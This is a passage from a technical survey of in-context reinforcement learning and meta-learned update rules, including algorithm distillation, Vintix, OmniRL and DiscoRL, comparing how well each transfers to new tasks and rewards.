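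The same tendency can hurt performance. When two arms' chances of giving a reward always added up to 1 in training, the networks did worse on arms with unrelated chances than a network trained on unrelated arms. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), RL² training that fully succeeds produces a copy of the Bayes-optimal policy. Like the ideal predictor of functions, this policy is the best on average for the training distribution but may do badly elsewhere.

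### Imitating a record of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, replaced reward with imitation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each history, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict every action in these histories from what came before it. The loss is

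$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action that the source algorithm took at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is its observation at that step, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to then. The loss is low when the transformer gives a high probability to the actions the source algorithm took. Rewards appear in the history, but nothing in the loss asks the transformer to increase them.

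Imitation leads to improvement because the histories improve. Suppose the source algorithm reached the goal in 20% of the episodes in the context, and typically reaches it in 25% of the next few. A transformer will predict the next actions slightly better if it accounts for this rise. When the transformer later acts on a new task with fixed weights, it does a little better than the behaviour in its context. The better episodes then enter the context, and the process repeats.

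The context must be long enough to show progress. When Laskin and colleagues varied its length, the first signs of learning appeared with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" also tests expert distillation, which uses the same transformer and context length but only the records of fully trained agents. These agents already know where the goal is and go straight to it. A transformer trained on their records never sees an agent search for a goal, so it has no search to imitate when it faces an unknown task. Expert data doesn't always have this gap. The Gittins method is an expert at playing machines with unknown odds, so its records include exploration.

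### Results on hidden goals and bandits

Three of the environments hide a goal that the agent can find only through rewards. In Dark Room, the agent knows its own position on a 9 by 9 grid and earns a reward whenever it is on the goal square. A harder version has a 17 by 17 grid and gives a reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be in any of 81 positions, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, the agent sees images of a three-dimensional pool and must find a hidden platform.

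The fourth environment is a ten-armed bandit. During training, the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in one test they favoured even-numbered arms 95% of the time. The source algorithm was UCB, which scores each arm by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for arms it has pulled less often.

| Test | Distillation compared with RL² | Expert distillation | Difference from training |
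|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, both versions | About equal | No improvement | Goal position |
| Dark Key-to-Door | About equal | Slight improvement | Combination of key and door positions |
| Watermaze | Within 13% | No improvement | Goal position |
| Bandit favouring odd arms | Both learned reliably | Better than chance | New odds |
| Bandit favouring even arms | Better, and close to UCB | Poor | Rare cases became common |

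All these test tasks belong to the same family as the training tasks, and none required a new kind of behaviour. The hidden-goal tests are new draws from the training distribution. The even-arm bandit is slightly further from the training tasks, but it does not quite test a region left out of training, because even arms were sometimes the better ones there too.

The even-arm result is less surprising given what each network learned. RL² gets more reward in training if it tries odd arms first. UCB treats all arms alike, so a network that copies it well should have no preference for odd ones. Here the source algorithm supplied the kind of symmetry that is built into VSML.

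The distilled networks also learned from much less experience than their source algorithms. In the Dark environments, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent at once, all contributing to the same weights. Each saved history came from a single copy, so the transformer learned to improve at that copy's pace from only one stream of experience. Laskin and colleagues achieved a similar speed-up with a single-agent source by keeping every tenth episode of each history. The source algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores, although they needed a separate set of weights for each task.

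### Does the network improve or recognize?

These results do not show whether the network relies on identifying the task or has learned a rule for improving, such as repeating whatever earned a reward, which would also work on unfamiliar tasks.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, argue for task identification. They show that the best possible imitator, given a context $x$, chooses action $a$ with probability

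$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, M),$$

where $M$ ranges over the training tasks. On their reading, the network infers which task it faces and then does what the source algorithm would do there.

But the source algorithm is not given the task's identity either, and chooses actions based only on its own history. If the context contains that whole history, $P(a \mid x, M)$ is the same for every $M$. Since the probabilities $P(M \mid x)$ add up to 1, the formula reduces to the source algorithm's own rule, and a model can imitate it perfectly without identifying the task.

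Identification matters when part of the history is missing. Suppose UCB is playing two machines, and the context shows only its last ten pulls, all on the left machine. The network can infer that the right machine did badly earlier, but its estimate of how badly depends on which machines were common in training. Similar information is missing when a history covers only one of 100 agents, or when nine out of ten episodes are removed. The shortcuts that made the distilled networks learn faster therefore also made knowledge of the training tasks more useful.

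Laskin and colleagues also put records of weak, middling and strong agents from held-out Dark Room tasks into the context. Expert distillation roughly maintained the performance of the agent in its context, while algorithm distillation improved on it until it was nearly optimal. A learned improvement rule would explain this result, but so would task identification, because a single reward in Dark Room reveals exactly where the goal is.

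The results from varying the number of training tasks are also ambiguous. On Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing on the test tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best networks had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. With 37 training tasks, the key had been in at most 37 of the 81 squares, so some learning may have involved unfamiliar positions. But an agent can often reach an unfamiliar square by blending what it learned about nearby squares. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares this to training on the black squares of a chessboard and testing on the white ones.

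A more decisive test would leave half of the room out of training and place the test goal there. The context would also need to include a successful visit to that goal, since otherwise the agent might fail only because it never searched that half. If the network had learned an improvement rule, it should return to the goal, and over several episodes its behaviour should change roughly as the source algorithm's would from the same history. If it could only identify tasks, it would head for the most similar training goal, much as the transformers trained on single waves produced one wave when the examples combined two.

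Moeini and colleagues took a step in this direction. They added obstacles that carry a cost, and placed most goals and obstacles near the centre of the map in training but near the edge in testing. Edge positions were therefore possible but rare in training. On the grid, distillation still learned, but more slowly and less well than a network trained directly on reward and cost, as in RL². With simulated robots, the distilled network's rewards rose but its costs did not fall. In the even-arm bandit, by contrast, distillation had transferred better than RL². Neither training method is better in general, and the choice of source algorithm probably explains part of the difference.

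### What should the network imitate?

Learning histories are expensive to produce, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Lee and colleagues introduced the decision-pretrained transformer in 2023. It receives some experience from a task and a current state, and learns to predict the best action there. The answers come from someone who knows the task, so the best possible predictor is

$$\pi(a \mid s, x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, \pi^*_M(a \mid s),$$

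where $\pi^*_M$ is the optimal policy for task $M$ and $s$ is the current state. Here the task does not cancel out, even when the context is complete, because different tasks have different best actions. This method therefore trains task identification directly. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it earned more than algorithm distillation on Dark Key-to-Door, but it needed to know the optimal actions during training, and these are often unavailable.

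Another substitute is to add random actions to a good policy. If the share of random actions shrinks from one episode to the next, the record looks like learning, although the underlying policy was good from the start. Moeini and colleagues tried noise-generated histories in their grid world with obstacles, and the resulting network failed on the edge tasks. They explain that noise produces random variations in behaviour but no organized exploration. The analysis above suggests another reason, which is that the expert's actions depend on the goal's location from the start, so a network can predict them only by inferring the task. They tested only one environment with costs, and noise may do less harm where the agent has no obstacles to learn about.

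Recurrent algorithm distillation, which Ma, Zheng and Xiao published in September 2026, still uses real learning histories but reduces the computation that long ones require. A transformer's computation grows steeply with the length of its context, so earlier versions dropped the oldest experience. The new method keeps the most recent steps in full and uses a second transformer to repeatedly compress older experience into a small, fixed number of vectors. On Dark Room, it scored higher than ordinary algorithm distillation while using about a fifth of the computation per action.

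The clearest test of a distilled network's memory was a bandit task interrupted halfway through by 50 meaningless steps. A network with a short context lost what it had learned and had to explore again. One with a long context handled the 50-step interruption but did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps. The recurrent version matched UCB at both new lengths. It had therefore learned to handle a range of one parameter, the length of the delay, that was left out of training, though the bandits themselves were still new draws.

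*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026) returns to the problem of costs, using a hand-built teacher that does not know the task. The teacher searches until it meets its first reward or cost, exploring more when it has more of its cost budget left. It then switches to an expert policy that uses what it has found. Unlike records of ordinary experts, its records therefore show both search and skilled behaviour.

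The change of teacher seems to have helped a lot. On two tasks with simulated running robots, distillation from an ordinary safe learning algorithm had always scored below zero. With the new teacher, it scored 206.7 and 350.9 in the final episodes, although other details of the training may also have changed. In a navigation task where the older version rarely reached the goal, the new one did so in 49% of the final episodes, but in only 17% on a similar task with a different robot. People had to design the teacher's search routine, expert policy and signal for switching between them separately for each environment, so the wider success came partly from their working out in advance how to explore each kind of task.

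Kwon and colleagues also added a correction outside the distilled policy. The network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the system changes the action probabilities to

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}.$$

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the probability of the higher-cost action from 50% to 27%. A fixed formula raises $\lambda$ after an episode that goes over budget and lowers it after one that stays under, so part of the adaptation no longer depends on what the network has learned. The corrected system had a lower average cost than plain distillation in all five environments, but it received less reward in four of them. In the fifth, one of the running tasks, it went over budget more often (15.8% of episodes versus 12.3%).

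## Does changing the reward redirect an in-context learner?

An in-context reinforcement learner has fixed weights, so giving it a new goal requires changing its input. For most of these learners, the reward is the closest thing to a goal in the input. The context contains past rewards, so a different reward rule produces a different context and can lead to different actions. Kirsch and colleagues note that the network must also receive its own last action to learn which actions earned which rewards. But a network that receives the reward won't necessarily act to increase it.

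### Two ways to respond to a reward

In Dark Room, one square on a 9 by 9 grid gives a reward. A network trained on many such rooms could learn goal inference, which treats a reward as a clue about which square is the goal. It could also learn reward maximization, which means finding out what raises the reward and doing more of it. Both methods work when only the location of the rewarded square changes.

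Some more unusual rooms don't distinguish the two methods either. Suppose every square gives a reward except one. An agent that infers goals gets a reward almost at once, stays where it is as if it had found the goal, and gets the maximum total. A better test would give each square a different reward, from 1 to 81 points, in random order. The goal-inferring agent would still stay on the first square it tried, which gives 41 points on average. An agent that tried 20 squares and then returned to the best one would get about 78 points per step from then on.

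Another test reverses the reward's sign, so the agent loses a point on one square and gets nothing on the others. An agent that treats any unusual signal as marking a goal would keep returning to the penalized square. Avoiding that square would be weaker evidence of reward maximization, because an agent searching for a goal also moves on from squares that give no reward.

More generally, suppose an experimenter replaces every reward $r$ with $cr + d$ in episodes of $T$ steps. An episode's total reward $R$ becomes

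$$cR + dT.$$

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ leaves the best policy unchanged, while a negative $c$ makes the worst policy the best. A reward maximizer should handle both changes, but a network that recognizes tasks by the size of their rewards could misidentify the task even when $c$ is positive.

These variants of Dark Room are only illustrations, and published experiments usually only move the goal. For example, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses a 10 by 10 room, with 80 goal positions for training and the other 20 for testing. This tests whether a network can infer goal positions it wasn't trained on, but it could pass without being able to pursue any other kind of reward.

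### New and reversed goals in familiar environments

Goal inference can also work well outside grid worlds. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer on 209 control tasks, including 45 from Meta-World, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm. They then tested it on the same 45 tasks with new goal positions. Without any demonstrations, Vintix II reached 85% on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the performance of the demonstrator that supplied the training data. An earlier agent, REGENT, did slightly worse even though it received 100 expert episodes.

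Ant-Dir is closer to a reversed-reward test. A simulated four-legged robot must run either forwards or backwards, and it can learn which only from its experience, including the rewards. Kirsch trained transformers on records of PPO, a hand-designed reinforcement learning algorithm, as it learned this task. A transformer trained on one direction improved at that direction but did not learn the other. Switching direction reverses the sign of the reward for forward speed, so this transformer had not learned to maximize reward in general. Its training did little to encourage this, because the goal was always the same.

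A transformer trained on both directions could learn either one from experience, but in some runs it went in the wrong direction and kept going. Kirsch suspects that the network settles on a task early and then responds to familiar states regardless of the rewards. The ordinary recurrent agent failed in a similar way when it kept collecting hearts after they began to lower its score.

Changes in reward scale are harder to assess because designers often remove them. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system whose designers multiplied each task's rewards by a factor chosen for that task and normalized the observations. This made it harder for the network to recognize tasks from raw numbers, so it had to rely more on its experience, and performance improved significantly. Because the rewards were rescaled, we can't tell from the results how the network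 would respond to rewards of an unfamiliar size.

### Rewards that change during a run

The problem is harder when the reward rule changes after the agent has gathered experience. An agent that relies on its past successes can then choose the wrong action. Run and Ding describe this as a problem of deciding which parts of the context still apply.

Suppose a program has pulled the left of two slot machines 100 times and won 90 times. The machines then swap odds, so the left one pays 10% of the time and the right one 90%. If the program switches only when the left machine's win rate over all pulls falls below one half, it will need about 100 more pulls to switch, but if it counts only the last ten pulls, it will need about five.

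Run and Ding recommend measuring dynamic regret, which compares the agent's rewards with those of the best policy at each moment:

$$\sum_t \left(r_t^* - r_t\right),$$

where $r_t^*$ is the expected reward of the best action under the rule in force at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the expected reward of the action taken. In the example, the program with the long memory loses about 80 points before it switches, and the program with the short memory loses about 4. But a short memory makes the program more likely to abandon a good machine after a few unlucky pulls. It also discards evidence that would become useful again if the old odds returned.

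Vintix II seems poorly suited to reward switches. Its training contexts contain shuffled experience from a single task, so training doesn't teach it to give recent rewards more weight than old ones. The context holds about 40 episodes of a Meta-World task, so if the goal moved, evidence about the old goal could mislead the network for up to 40 episodes. Algorithm distillation keeps experience in order, which allows a network to learn that recent rewards matter more. But if the reward rule never changes within a training history, the network is not trained to detect a change.

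Run and Ding recommend testing whether an agent can cope with such changes by varying how often the rule changes and how visible each change is, then measuring how quickly the agent recovers.

### From one robot to others

In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) tested transfer to new robots. They recorded PPO's learning on Ant, a four-legged robot, and trained a transformer to predict PPO's actions. They skipped several of PPO's updates between consecutive stretches of recorded experience so that the transformer would learn to improve faster than PPO had.

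To create variety, they applied random matrices to the data, much as GPICL had done with images:

$$(s, a, r) \;\rightarrow\; (S_j s,\; A_j a,\; r),$$

where $s$ is the observation, $a$ is the action, and $S_j$ and $A_j$ are the matrices for task $j$. The new observations always had 64 numbers and the new actions had 16. This hid which number belonged to which joint, and it also gave robots with different bodies a common format. The rewards stayed the same, so every training task rewarded the same thing.

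Kirsch and colleagues then tested the transformer on three unfamiliar problems. In Reacher, a jointed arm must touch a target. In HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged robot must run, and in Cartpole, a cart must keep a pole balanced. The bodies, dynamics and rewards were all new, which is the largest of the four grades of shift, yet the transformer's returns (total reward per episode) rose with experience on all three problems.

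According to Kirsch's thesis, the transformer tended to learn from fewer steps than PPO, but its returns stopped improving early, at a much lower level. On HalfCheetah they stayed between roughly −200 and −100, while PPO's rose well above 1,000. In their slides, Kirsch and colleagues called these "early results".

The transformer could also have raised its HalfCheetah score from −200 to −100 just by making smaller movements. The task rewards forward speed and penalizes effort, so a robot that never moved would score about zero. The transformer could have learned to make smaller movements from PPO, whose actions usually become less random as it learns. Reacher penalizes effort too, so smaller movements would also help there. Kirsch and colleagues didn't test the three new robots with the reward reversed or hidden. If the transformer's behaviour changed in the same way without a useful reward,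 it would not be maximizing reward.

Theory gives some reason to think that one set of weights could use rewards properly across tasks. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, study value estimation, which means predicting how much future reward a policy will earn from each state. They prove that a transformer layer can carry out one round of a standard update:

$$V(\cdot) \leftarrow V(\cdot) + \alpha \sum_t b_t\, \kappa(s_t, \cdot), \qquad b_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

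Here $V$ is the estimated value, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The error $b_t$ is positive when the outcome is better than the current estimate. Attention can compute $\kappa$, which measures how similar two states are. The update raises the estimated value of states similar to those where the error was positive.

This transformer's estimates start at zero, and every later estimate is a weighted sum of the rewards in the context. Reversing the sign of every reward therefore reverses the sign of every estimate, and doubling the rewards doubles the estimates, whatever the rewards are for.

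However, He and colleagues chose the weights in this proof by hand, and the transformer estimates values but doesn't choose actions. Their experiments used several Meta-World tasks, which all have the same robot arm and format. They also applied a transformer trained on one task to others, and related its success or failure to how well its measure of similarity suited the new task. That measure is fixed, although different tasks may need different ones. Value can also differ sharply between similar states, which makes it hard to estimate from nearby experience.

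### Many environments in one network

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) trained in-context learning agents on twelve Procgen games at once and tested them on four others. Procgen is a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Adding a memory that looks up relevant past experience raised average scores, even on the four new games, but no agent improved with experience during the tests. All the games use images of the same size, so an unfamiliar format doesn't explain this lack of improvement.

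The first Vintix was trained on 87 tasks from four groups of environments. It performed well under moderate changes in dynamics. In more viscous surroundings, or with gravity changed by 10%, it still came close to the demonstrator's performance, though it took longer. On simulated industrial tasks, where a control setting had ranged from 0 to 75 in training, it did only slightly worse at settings from 80 to 100.

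Entirely new tasks were much harder. The table shows examples for Vintix and the best results for Vintix II, on the same scale from random behaviour to the demonstrator's performance.

| System | Context at the start | New task or group of tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintix | Empty | Unlocking a door with a robot arm | 47% |
| Vintix | Empty | Opening a door with two robot hands | 31% |
| Vintix | Empty | Picking an object out of a bin | About 0% |
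| Vintix | Empty | Handling a kettle with two robot hands | Below 0% |
| Vintix II | Expert demonstrations | Driving | 102% |
| Vintix II | Expert demonstrations | Standard control problems | 100% |
| Vintix II | Expert demonstrations | Heating and cooling buildings | 92% |
| Vintix II | Expert demonstrations | Managing energy in groups of buildings | 78% |

The 31% score is weak evidence of learning because it stayed roughly level throughout the test. Vintix's training may partly explain the lack of improvement. Its training histories came from expert policies with random noise that gradually faded, and a network trained on such histories learns to identify which expert to copy. For a task unlike any in training, it has no suitable expert to copy.

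Vintix II did much better, but its highest scores are weak evidence of how it uses reward, because a network can imitate the good actions in expert demonstrations while ignoring the rewards shown with them. The same dispute has arisen over language models. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that these models do reinforcement learning in context, while *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that they do something closer to imitation.

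Starting a model without demonstrations is a better test of whether it uses reward. On held-out tasks in eight of the ten groups, Vintix II did about as well without demonstrations as with them. In most groups, giving it more demonstrations made little difference. It may have needed very little experience, or the new tasks may have been so similar to the training tasks that it had already learned roughly what to do. From the first episode, it performed almost as well as the demonstrator on four groups of training tasks.

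Without demonstrations, Vintix II fell behind on new tasks for the robot arm and the two robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such agents are good at using what they have found but limited in their ability to explore. A reward can't redirect an agent that never finds it, so some failures on new goals may happen because the agent didn't explore enough.

All 46 held-out tasks came from the same ten groups as the training tasks. Vintix and Vintix II have separate input and output networks for each format, so they can't run in an entirely unfamiliar kind of environment, such as one with a robot that has a new format, whatever the reward. The random matrices that Kirsch and colleagues used remove this obstacle, but they also hide useful information, such as which inputs describe neighbouring joints.

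### Random worlds

Another approach is to generate a very wide range of worlds, so that a network can't do well by recognizing a few of them. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained in a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. The agent got several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. It received a reward only when it met the goal, and some tasks required it to experiment or use tools. The training and test tasks came from the same generator, so the new games tested how well the agent could adapt within one format but not whether it could transfer to another.

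Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, removed nearly all the recognizable content from their training worlds, which consist of numbered states and actions with random rules for where each action leads and what reward it gives. A world with only one state is a bandit. They trained a network called OmniRL on these worlds alone, using up to 512,000 steps of experience in one context. It learned to predict the best action at each step, while the experience in its context came from a mixture of good and bad policies.

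OmniRL needed at least 10,000 different worlds to move from recognizing familiar tasks to learning new ones. This fits the distinction between goal inference and reward maximization. A network trained on only a few reward rules can learn to tell them apart. But when almost any rule is possible, the network has to find out which one applies by measuring what each action leads to and how much reward it gives, so goal inference and reward maximization become nearly the same.

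The worlds are partly random but share a common pattern. Wang and colleagues arranged the states so that an agent acting at random becomes exponentially less likely to reach the more valuable ones, which makes the tasks demanding. If each step up the ranking halved the chance, the agent would be about a million times less likely to reach a state 20 steps higher. Reversing the rewards would tend to put the best states where random actions already lead, so even in these worlds it would test something outside the usual training tasks.

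Wang and colleagues report that OmniRL can learn entirely new tasks after long experience. But *ICR-RL* (2025) points out that OmniRL accepts only discrete environments, so it can't directly control a robot whose joints move continuously. ICR-RL avoids this limit by using TabPFN, the transformer for tables, to make predictions inside a hand-designed reinforcement learning method. TabPFN had no training on reinforcement learning, so the ability to pursue a new reward comes largely from the surrounding method.

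OmniRL's wider range also came with slower adaptation, possibly because it has to search more. In Dark Room, an agent that has learned that only one square is rewarded can stop searching at the first reward, but an agent that allows for a different reward on every square has to keep looking. That extra search is wasted in an ordinary Dark Room, where only one square is rewarded.

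## Do learned reinforcement learning update rules transfer better?

An in-context agent uses one set of fixed weights both to choose actions and to learn from the results. Researchers can separate these jobs by meta-training one network, called an update rule, to determine how the weights of a second network change, while the second network chooses the actions. Update rules have transferred further than in-context agents, in one case from grid worlds to Atari games. But they work inside a learning system that people designed, and the agents they train need far more experience on each new task than in-context agents do.

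### What the rule receives

The learned policy gradient, which Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, shows how this works. The rule is a recurrent network that reads a short stretch of an agent's experience backwards. For each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's predictions before and after the step. These predictions are lists of 30 numbers, and the designers did not decide what the numbers should mean. The rule outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target $\hat y$ for the predictions. The agent's weights $\theta$ then change in the direction

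$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D\big(y_\theta(s) \,\|\, \hat y\big)\right].$$

The first term makes action $a$ more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second moves the predictions $y_\theta(s)$ towards their target by reducing the difference $D$ between them, weighted by $\alpha_y$. Backpropagation computes the gradients, and an ordinary optimizer applies them.

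Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines with equal probability, using one adjustable score for each, and the left machine pays out. If the rule outputs $\hat\pi = 1$ and the step size is 1, the probability of playing left rises from 50% to about 73%. The rule received only a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.5, so its output would have been the same if the right machine had paid. Like the symmetric agent SymLA, it therefore can't memorize which machine is better. It also can't memorize the layout of a maze, because it doesn't receive the agent's observations. This also lets it run on tasks with any kind of observation and any number of actions.

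A rule can still rely on other regularities in its training tasks. For example, a rule that outputs 1 when the reward is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise would work well if every reward were 0 or 1. If the rewards were 2 or 3 instead, the rule would reinforce every choice, and the agent would probably settle on a machine by chance.

### Transfer between simulated robots

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced MetaGenRL, an earlier system that learns a loss function instead of targets. A recurrent network takes an episode as input and outputs a loss, and gradient descent on that loss updates the policy's weights. The network's inputs also include estimates of future reward from a critic, a second network trained with a standard hand-designed method. In the outer loop, the critic estimates whether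 a policy update would raise future reward, which provides the meta-gradient.

The learned loss has about 15,000 weights, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic. Kirsch and colleagues argue that its small size and its separation from the policy make overfitting harder. To test this, they meta-trained on pairs of control tasks, then used the fixed loss to train new policies from random weights for a million steps. The tasks included HalfCheetah, Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Lunar Lander (a spacecraft that must land safely).

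| Meta-training tasks | Test task | MetaGenRL | RL² | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Hopper | HalfCheetah (familiar) | 2185 | 5180 | 1455 |
| HalfCheetah, Lunar Lander | Hopper (new) | 2363 | 5 | 1894 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper | Lunar Lander (new) | 18 | −479 | 187 |

RL², the in-context learner, did far better than MetaGenRL on the familiar task but failed on the new ones. MetaGenRL beat PPO on Hopper but not on Lunar Lander. TD3, a stronger hand-designed algorithm, beat MetaGenRL on both, scoring 2718 on Hopper and 288 on Lunar Lander.

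Adding two more walking robots and more agents to meta-training raised the score on Hopper only to 2452, while the score on Lunar Lander fell to −148. Training on more walking robots may help little with landing a spacecraft. MetaGenRL also depended heavily on its critic. When Kirsch and colleagues removed the critic's estimates from the inputs, new policies made no meaningful progress.

### From toy environments to Atari

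The learned policy gradient has no critic, so a substitute had to emerge from meta-training. Oh and colleagues meta-trained it in 15 toy environments. Ten were grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid, and five were chains of states in which the first action usually matters most because it determines the reward at the end. The agent's 30 numbers came to encode future reward. A small separate network could recover the expected reward from them almost as accurately as from a standard method's estimates.

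The test used 57 Atari games. Both their formats and their dynamics were new, which is the largest of the four grades of shift. Agents trained with the rule exceeded human performance on 14 games. They did better than agents trained with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on a few games but worse overall. Transfer improved with more toy environments, and the chains were particularly helpful.

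Oh and colleagues relied partly on Atari games to develop the rule. They chose the final rule and its settings based on results from two of the games, Breakout and Boxing, and added a hand-designed correction that slightly improved Atari scores. But the rule's meta-training included nothing like the other 55 games, so the transfer was still large.

*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) kept the same kind of update rule but changed how the training grid worlds were chosen. Its method, GROOVE, favours worlds where agents trained with the rule fall furthest behind a reference algorithm. GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 Atari games and the original method on 17, with one tie. Both performed worse than the best hand-designed algorithms, but the comparison is good evidence that the choice of training tasks affects transfer.

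### DeepMind's discovered rule

"Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms", published in *Nature* in 2025, describes DiscoRL, a much larger version of this approach. In *disco rl*, a summary of the article, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain that meta-training produces a network that defines the loss for both the agent's policy and its predictions. Some of these predictions are familiar, such as the value of an action, while others have no preset meaning. The rule also keeps a memory between updates.

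| Version | Meta-training environments | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same games, plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Oh and colleagues (2025) report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. It performed well in held-out environments with radically different observations and actions, and with agents much larger than those in meta-training. Luo and Li (2026) report in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that the released rule, Disco103, matches or surpasses hand-designed policy-gradient methods on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Only Crafter, a survival game, tests transfer, because Disco103 was meta-trained on the other two.

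DiscoRL improved as its training environments became more numerous, varied and complex, and as it received more experience overall. It is unclear how much of its advantage over the 2020 learned policy gradient came from variety, because the rule's design and the amount of computing used also changed. Meta-training Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, while the learned policy gradient took 16 older cores for about 24 hours, so Disco103 used roughly 320 times as many core-hours.

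### Tests by other researchers

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, which let others test it under different conditions. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small agents for 4 million steps on each of six tasks and compared it with DQN, a hand-designed method best known for its 2015 Atari results. The Atari agents received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images. *GREMLIN* also tested a new rule, meta-trained on 16 games made from random neural networks.

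| Task | DQN | Disco103 | Rule from random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| Lunar Lander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six tasks, including two Atari games that had been in its meta-training in image form. One reason may be that these runs lasted only 4 million steps, while agents in DiscoRL's meta-training learned for between 20 million and 200 million. Learned optimizers tend to work best on runs about as long as those in their meta-training. On Qbert, Disco103's average score was still rising, from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 at the end.

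The rule learned from random games closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on four similar games left out of its meta-training. It did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. But the rule came from a single meta-training run that used less than 1% of the experience used for Disco57, so these results are weak evidence about how good a rule random games could produce.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103 on small problems designed to isolate particular abilities. In Catch, a paddle must catch a falling object. Disco103 still learned this game well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, while A2C scored near zero at both extremes. When Luo reset the rule's memory after every update, the smallest multiplier at which it still learned well rose from 0.001 to 1. The rule had therefore learned to use its memory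 to cope with small rewards, which is a useful and fairly general ability.

Disco103's other apparent strengths were not unique to it. When Luo reversed the sign of the reward during training, agents using Disco103 and agents using A2C both recovered to nearly perfect scores. Disco103 also did no better than A2C or DQN at DeepSea, where an agent must make a long series of correct moves to find a reward. All three usually succeeded at a depth of 12 and became unreliable at greater depths.

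When Disco103 and DQN stored the same amount of past experience, DQN recovered slightly better after the controls in Catch were reversed. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better in the original comparison, but there DQN was relearning from a large store of experience gathered under the old controls, so the result reflected the effect of the store as well as the update rule.

Luo and Li tested Disco103 on multi-agent tasks, where each agent's partner is also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's total reward rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the total was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent's own skill had not improved. The rule did better in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where agents trained with Disco103 averaged 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with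 a team version of PPO.

### Other ways to find a rule

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched for loss functions written as formulas instead of meta-training a neural network to produce updates. Starting from scratch on simple control tasks and grid worlds, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard way to improve a prediction of future reward by using later predictions. Narrow training tasks therefore produced a general rule, although the designers chose the operations from which the formulas were built. Starting from DQN, the search also found variants that worked well on Atari games.

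In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same learned components. They meta-trained neural networks, trained other networks to copy them, fitted formulas to them, and asked o3-mini, a 2025 language model, to write new algorithms as code.

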